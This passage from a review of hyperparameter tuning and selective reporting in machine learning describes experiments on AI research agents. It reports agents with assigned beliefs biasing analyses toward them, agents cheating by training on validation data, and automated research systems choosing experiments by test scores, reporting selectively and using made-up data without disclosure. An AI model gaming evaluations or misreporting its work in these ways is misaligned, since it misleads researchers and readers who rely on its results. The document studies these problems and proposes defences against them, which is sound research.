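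Other conferences ask for similar information. NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist and publishes the answers, according to the instructions reproduced in *FormCoach* (2025). The checklist's questions, quoted in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), cover how the authors chose their hyperparameters and whether they report error bars. A more specific checklist, reproduced in *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (2026), covers the number and range of values tried for each hyperparameter and the rule for choosing among them.

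Even a specific checklist question may not produce the information. *LLMs Know More Than Words* (2025) answered "no" to that item and to the one about the number of runs, which tells readers what is missing but does not supply it. A false "yes" is worse, and *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that checklists rely entirely on authors' own answers.

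Coakley and colleagues tested whether checklists sped up the improvement in documentation. They compared the yearly trend before and after each of the five conferences introduced a checklist or similar guideline, separately for each of the seven kinds of information. The trend became steeper in only 15 of the 35 cases, so there was no sign of a general effect.

This is a weak test, though. ICML introduced its checklist in 2023, so its later trend rests on two years of data. The test also can't detect a checklist's effect if reporting rose immediately but the trend afterwards stayed the same. Hardware reporting did grow faster at all five conferences, most of all at NeurIPS, where growth rose from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points a year. Authors can describe their hardware in one line, so checklists may work best for facts that take little effort to report. Descriptions of the experimental setup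 improved faster at NeurIPS after its checklist, but the trend worsened at the other four conferences.

### Releasing every run

Shared code lets other people repeat the winning run. *ReproBridge* (2026) reports an attempt to do this for 36 papers sampled from the ICML 2026 Spotlight papers with code. Of 1,463 published measurements, 70.3% had numerically compatible results. But the attempt covered only each paper's own method, not the baselines. Repeating one configuration also gives no information about the other 59 in the team's grid.

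A log of every run would provide the missing information. The team could publish a table of 120 rows, 60 for each method, listing each run's configuration, seed, validation score, running time and any failure. Readers could then draw tuning curves, check whether the winning configuration lay at the edge of its search range and count how often each method won, without training a model. Researchers can also use logs to answer questions that the people who made them did not ask, as Schneider and colleagues did in their study of overtuning.

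The log has to be complete, and outsiders can rarely verify that it is. Cooper and colleagues imagined a demon that deceived people with accurate logs by erasing the inconvenient ones. Dodge and colleagues cite a proposal to keep a time-stamped record of results throughout a project, which would make later omissions harder to hide. Published material can also disappear. Of the 67 papers with links in Destefanis and colleagues' sample, 24 had at least one link that no longer worked.

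Small rewards may encourage people to share. Bell and Kampman cite a psychology journal where the share of papers with public data rose from 3% to 39% after it introduced badges for open practices. A badge for complete run logs would be easy for a machine-learning conference to try, but logs also reveal failed attempts, so authors might be less willing to release them than data.

### Preregistration

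The team could preregister its comparison by publicly committing in advance to search the same 60 configurations for both methods, select each method's configuration with the highest validation accuracy, retrain both with five new seeds, and use the test set once. If the new method then lost, the team could still lower the learning rate and try again, but it would have to report the second attempt as exploratory.

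Good search ranges are hard to predict for a new method. Bell and Kampman suggest that researchers could preregister the tuning algorithm rather than the ranges, or run preliminary experiments and keep them clearly separate from the final test. They also note that psychologists disagree about whether preregistration suits computational research and method development.

A preregistered plan with one analysis path gives the result for only that path, so researchers could preregister a multiverse instead, as Short and colleagues recommend. Readers would then notice if the researchers later dropped unfavourable universes.

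Registered reports also change the incentive to find positive results, because reviewers judge the question and methods before the experiments begin and the journal publishes an accepted study whatever the outcome. By 2021, major machine-learning conferences had hosted several workshops for preregistered papers only. These workshops show some interest in preregistration, but not that it has changed how most researchers tune their models.

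### Judging one result

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) sets a sensible minimum for authors, which includes the number of runs, the seeds and a tuning procedure that they apply to the baselines too. To judge the team's claim of 84% against 82%, a reader needs somewhat more:

| Information | What the team should report | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | Every learning rate, batch size and weight decay tried, and the settings held fixed | Whether the best value was at the edge |
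| Number of trials | 60 per method, plus any abandoned searches | How much selection bias to expect |
| Selection rule | The metric, the data and the training step used to choose the winner | Whether the test set influenced the choice |
| Baseline's tuning | Its own ranges, trials and winning configuration | Whether unequal tuning could explain the lead |
| Seeds | How many, what they changed, and whether 84% is a mean or a maximum | Whether chance could explain the lead |
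| Other scores | The validation scores of all 120 runs | Whether the lead depends on a few settings |
| Timing | Which choices the team made before seeing results | Whether it could have adjusted them to get a win |

Some well-known code chooses settings on the same data that it uses for the final score. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* found that this usually did little harm when every method was tuned that way. In nearly half of the searches on CIFAR-10, tuning on test data led to the same configuration as tuning on validation data. But the comparison is unfair if only one method is tuned on test data, so authors should state which data they used to tune each method.

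Suppose a team reports that its new method beats a baseline, but says only that it tuned both. The baseline may have had only five tuning trials, and each score may have come from a single run. Extra tuning of the new method and variation between seeds could then explain the whole difference, so a reader would have little reason to believe the new method is better.

Now suppose the team reports that it gave both methods 60 tuning trials and sensible hyperparameter ranges, then retrained each method's best configuration with five new seeds before using the test set. If the new method still averages 84% and the baseline 82%, and scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the lead is about three times its standard error. This is good evidence that the new method's chosen configuration beats the baseline's on this task. But if the baseline scored higher in 50 of the 60 matched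 pairs in the log, someone who plans to use the new method without tuning it should probably keep the baseline.

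## Experiments with AI agents that choose the analysis

An AI agent is a language model that writes and runs code, reads the output and chooses what to try next. The software it runs in can record every attempt, including unsuccessful ones, so it is easy to collect the complete run logs that people seldom publish. Agents also make each attempt so easy that anyone who wants a particular result can run a long search for it. Because an agent can restart the same study with no memory of the last attempt, researchers can change one thing, such as the opinions assigned to the agent, and see whether the conclusion changes.

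### Opposite beliefs, same data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents four disputed questions, each with a fixed dataset: whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they wrote two personas with opposing views, such as a scientist who wants much tougher immigration laws and one who wants them relaxed. They assigned each persona to 20 agents, for a total of 160. They gave every agent the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously and asked none for a particular result.

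Each agent fitted ten specifications (complete statistical analyses) in each of ten rounds and could see the earlier results as it worked. It then chose one of the 100 as its headline finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

For the immigration question, 42 human research teams had already used the same survey data to estimate how support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. On average, pro-immigration teams' estimates were 2.8 points higher than anti-immigration teams'. The gap between agents with opposing personas was 2.0 points, 72% of the gap between the human teams. The opposing personas also disagreed on the other three questions.

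Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The gap shrank to 0.8 points but remained highly significant. Both personas analysed the same shuffled data, so the difference must have come from the agents' choices.

The logs show how it arose. In the first round, the two personas' average results were nearly identical, and they moved apart as the agents decided what to try next. In one case, two agents with opposite views got practically the same negative estimate from a simple regression. One took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other blamed differences between countries and decided to control for them. (Across all the agents' analyses, that control in fact made a positive result less likely.)

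The headline findings were further apart than the round 10 averages, so the agents also favoured their own side when choosing what to report. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions. Comparing the headline findings with round 10 alone probably understates selection, because agents could choose a finding from any round and the gaps were smaller in earlier rounds.

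The prompts were not fully neutral, because they repeated each agent's perspective before every round and included the point that different control variables can change the sign of a result. The experiment therefore shows how agents respond to a repeated opinion. They may respond less to one passing remark from a user.

Most of the reports looked sound. An agent built on another company's model judged whether each analysis contained an error serious enough that nobody should trust the estimate, and 137 of the 160 (86%) passed. The gaps above come only from analyses that passed. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics also rated each of 40 analyses, and 31 (78%) passed by majority vote. But an agent had repaired faulty inference before the AI review, and the reviewers saw only a summary with about as much detail as a typical publication.

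These pass rates are good evidence that a reader of the final report would usually find nothing wrong, but weaker evidence that nothing was wrong. The AI reviewer and the human majority agreed on 70% of the 40 analyses, which is about how often two reviewers would agree if they passed 86% and 78% of analyses at random.

### The m-value

A p-value holds the analysis fixed and allows the data to vary. Miao and colleagues propose a counterpart, the m-value (m for multiverse), which holds the data fixed and varies the analysis. It is the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. If $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the plausible ones, and $t_0$ is the reported result, then

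$$m = 2\min\left\{P(T \le t_0),\; P(T \ge t_0)\right\}.$$

The factor of two allows for extreme results in either direction. To estimate the m-value, they use a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap, which worked as follows for the immigration question:

1. A language model writes three personas: one for, one against and one neutral.
2. Twenty agents work with each persona and log all 100 of their specifications, about 6,000 in total.
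3. The AI reviewer removes analyses with major errors, which left 4,392.
4. For any reported result, count the share of these analyses with a result at or below it and the share at or above it, and double the smaller share.

The agents' work cost about $100, and researchers can use the same 4,392 analyses to judge any claim about the question. One human analysis had a z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of −12.2, so its p-value was practically zero. Its m-value was 0.03, which means about 1.5% of the agents' analyses, or roughly 66, gave a z-statistic at least that low. The middle 95% of the agents' z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a significant effect in either direction.

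The 42 human teams had reported 897 analyses. If these were random draws from the agents' distribution, about 45 of them (5%) would have m-values below 0.05. In fact, 121 (13.5%) did. Miao and colleagues see signs of substantial selective reporting, especially among the significant results.

But 5% is the right expectation only if people who did not select their results would choose analyses the way the agents did. About a fifth of the human analyses, or about 180, used kinds of statistical model that no agent had tried. That is more than twice the excess of 76, so different working habits could explain the whole excess. Each team also contributed 21 analyses on average, so a few teams with unusual methods could account for much of the excess. Excluding the analyses unlike any the agents ran, and counting by team, would give a better estimate of how much selection there was.

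### Who decides which analyses are plausible

People still shaped this multiverse, although nobody had to list the options by hand. Miao and colleagues told the agents which seven kinds of choice to vary and gave each persona the same number of agents. The AI reviewer then decided what counted as a major error. Like any share of universes, an m-value depends on these decisions. When the team rebuilt the set with a different agent and language model, the m-value fell on the same side of 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses. That is reassuring about the choice of agent, but it doesn't test the seven kinds of choice or the review standard. Different language models may also overlook the same things, since they are trained on much of the same published research.

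A low m-value does not mean an analysis is wrong, either. Suppose 100 agents compare a new optimiser with AdamW. Ninety-eight copy the GPT-3 learning rate and find a large speed-up, while two tune AdamW properly and find almost none. The two careful analyses would have an m-value of 0.04. This would matter if researchers extended the method to evaluations of AI models, as Miao and colleagues suggest.

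### When agents search for support

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) had found a weaker effect of beliefs a few months earlier. Its 4,946 runs crossed three datasets with four language models and five personas. The agents tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. For each hypothesis, every agent had to estimate the same quantity.

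Of the five personas, one was neutral, one (the sceptic) expected the hypothesis to be false, and one (the believer) expected it to be true. The other two were told to search for supporting analyses, and the more extreme of them was told to find the strongest possible evidence by any means. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher for this most extreme persona than for the sceptic, depending on the dataset. The difference between the sceptic and the believer was modest.

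An AI auditor read the full record of every run and rejected a third of them, including 57% of those with the most extreme persona and 21% of those with the sceptical one. Rejecting these runs narrowed the differences between personas but did not eliminate them.

Differences in design could explain why beliefs mattered more in Miao and colleagues' experiment than in Bertran and colleagues'. Miao and colleagues' agents had to fit 100 specifications and read repeated reminders of their views, and their reviewer saw a summary instead of the full record. Bertran and colleagues also compared yes-or-no verdicts, which can stay the same when the estimates change. The freedom to choose what to estimate is a less likely explanation, because Miao and colleagues found a similar gap when they also fixed what the agents estimated.

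Bertran and colleagues also used agents to check one human team's published analysis from the study of referees. They gave the agents the choices the team had documented and let them make the rest. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's, so the undocumented choices mattered little. The same check would suit a machine-learning paper that leaves out some of its settings.

### Showing readers the alternatives

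Logged alternatives are useful only if readers take them into account. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with some knowledge of statistics whether having children affects how often people have affairs, and whether group size affects which capuchin monkeys win fights. Participants gave their beliefs about each question before and after reading what they understood to be an AI agent's analysis. They saw a single analysis for one question and either three or nine for the other. The single analysis was always the one with the highest or lowest result among nine reasonable ones.

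The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the result on display:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{final belief} - \text{initial belief}}{\text{displayed result} - \text{initial belief}}.$$

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and moves to 6 has given that result a weight of 0.6. On average, people gave extreme results 0.28 less weight when they saw several analyses, and their final beliefs were closer to the median of all nine analyses. But they hardly became less certain. They also spent over two minutes longer and found the display more demanding. Showing nine analyses had no clear advantage over showing three, although the comparison was imprecise because each group had only 24 people.

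The single analysis was always an extreme one, so the experiment measures something close to the worst case. Someone who saw only a typical analysis would have had less reason to end up far from the median.

### Agents that run machine-learning experiments

These experiments all concern statistical analysis of existing data, usually without a fresh test set that could expose a lucky choice. They show that an agent can reach a preferred conclusion through steps that each look reasonable, and this lesson also applies to machine learning. The 72% and 13.5% figures don't transfer because they describe one question about immigration, and 100 training runs of a large model cost far more than $1.68. A direct equivalent in machine learning would give agents opposing beliefs about SGD and Adam, let them choose the search spaces, and log every run. Researchers have instead studied narrower problems,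 mainly whether the scores of agents' best runs hold up on new data and which results automated systems report.

Much of the work on scores uses MLE-bench, in which agents enter past contests from the data-science website Kaggle. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a choice based on test scores also benefits from luck on the test set.

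Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, traced much of the problem to agents scoring their own work. An agent that splits the data itself can score well because of a lucky split or a bug, and one bug produced perfect validation scores. The researchers kept the splits constant, hid the labels, scored every solution outside the agent's control and kept separate data for choosing the final submission. After 72 hours on 30 contests, the agents' average percentile rank was 76.0, compared with 56.3 without these changes. The submissions the agents chose still fell almost four points short of the best ones by test score.

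They conclude that noisy evaluation rather than over-fitting caused the earlier losses, because choosing solutions by the scores that guided the search worked nearly as well as choosing them by scores the search had not used. But choosing a solution because it scored well on a lucky split is also selection bias. The new protocol changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped most.

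With large validation sets, agents may overfit very little. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave agents up to several hundred attempts to improve models on eight datasets, each with at least 5,000 validation examples. The agents saw validation scores but not the examples, and the scores stayed close to those on hidden data. The researchers think successful strategies depend little on the particular validation examples because a few words are enough to describe the strategies. In 38 of 41 cases, a fresh agent given the training data and a summary of the strategy in at most 32 tokens came within 5% of the original score or beat it.

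In another version, the agent learned only whether each model beat the best so far. This limits how much the agent can learn about the validation set. Over 50 attempts, the seventh improvement can come about in at most

$$\binom{49}{6} \approx 14 \text{ million}$$

ways. Even after allowing for every one of them, 5,000 validation examples are enough to put the chosen model's measured accuracy within 4.7 points of its true accuracy, with 95% confidence. The agents did at least as well as those that saw full scores.

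Agents can also cheat when the set-up makes it easy. Bertran, Roth and Wu gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. For several tasks, the researchers also used smaller validation sets or wrong labels. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on hidden data, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. A fresh agent given a short summary failed to match the score in every one of those 38 cases, but in only 6 of the other 64, so this kind of repetition is a promising test for cheating.

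A score that holds up on new data can still come from an unfair comparison. *MLS-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can invent better machine-learning methods. When no rule limited model size, agents could raise their scores by submitting larger models. The weaker agents in particular were better at tuning and applying known techniques than at developing new methods.

The most direct evidence of selective reporting comes from Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They tested two systems that carry out a research project and write the paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. In both, the language model that decides which experiment to pursue can see test scores. The researchers took 20 projects from each system, with five candidate experiments per project that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed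 only the test scores and let the systems choose again:

| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same way both times. Newer language models might ignore the scores more often, but hiding them is more reliable.

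Some of the systems' other choices had no apparent reason. Given two equally suitable metrics, Agent Laboratory reported only the first in all 20 runs. When the researchers listed the metrics in the opposite order, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data, or made up its own, in 5 of 20 runs, and its papers did not always mention this. In some of these runs it reported 100% accuracy on a task where deliberately wrong labels should have limited accuracy to 70% or 80%.

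Logs and code made such problems easier to find. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for four kinds of flaw in the finished papers alone, it was right 51% of the time, about as often as it would have been by guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the flaw. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for research that AI systems produce.
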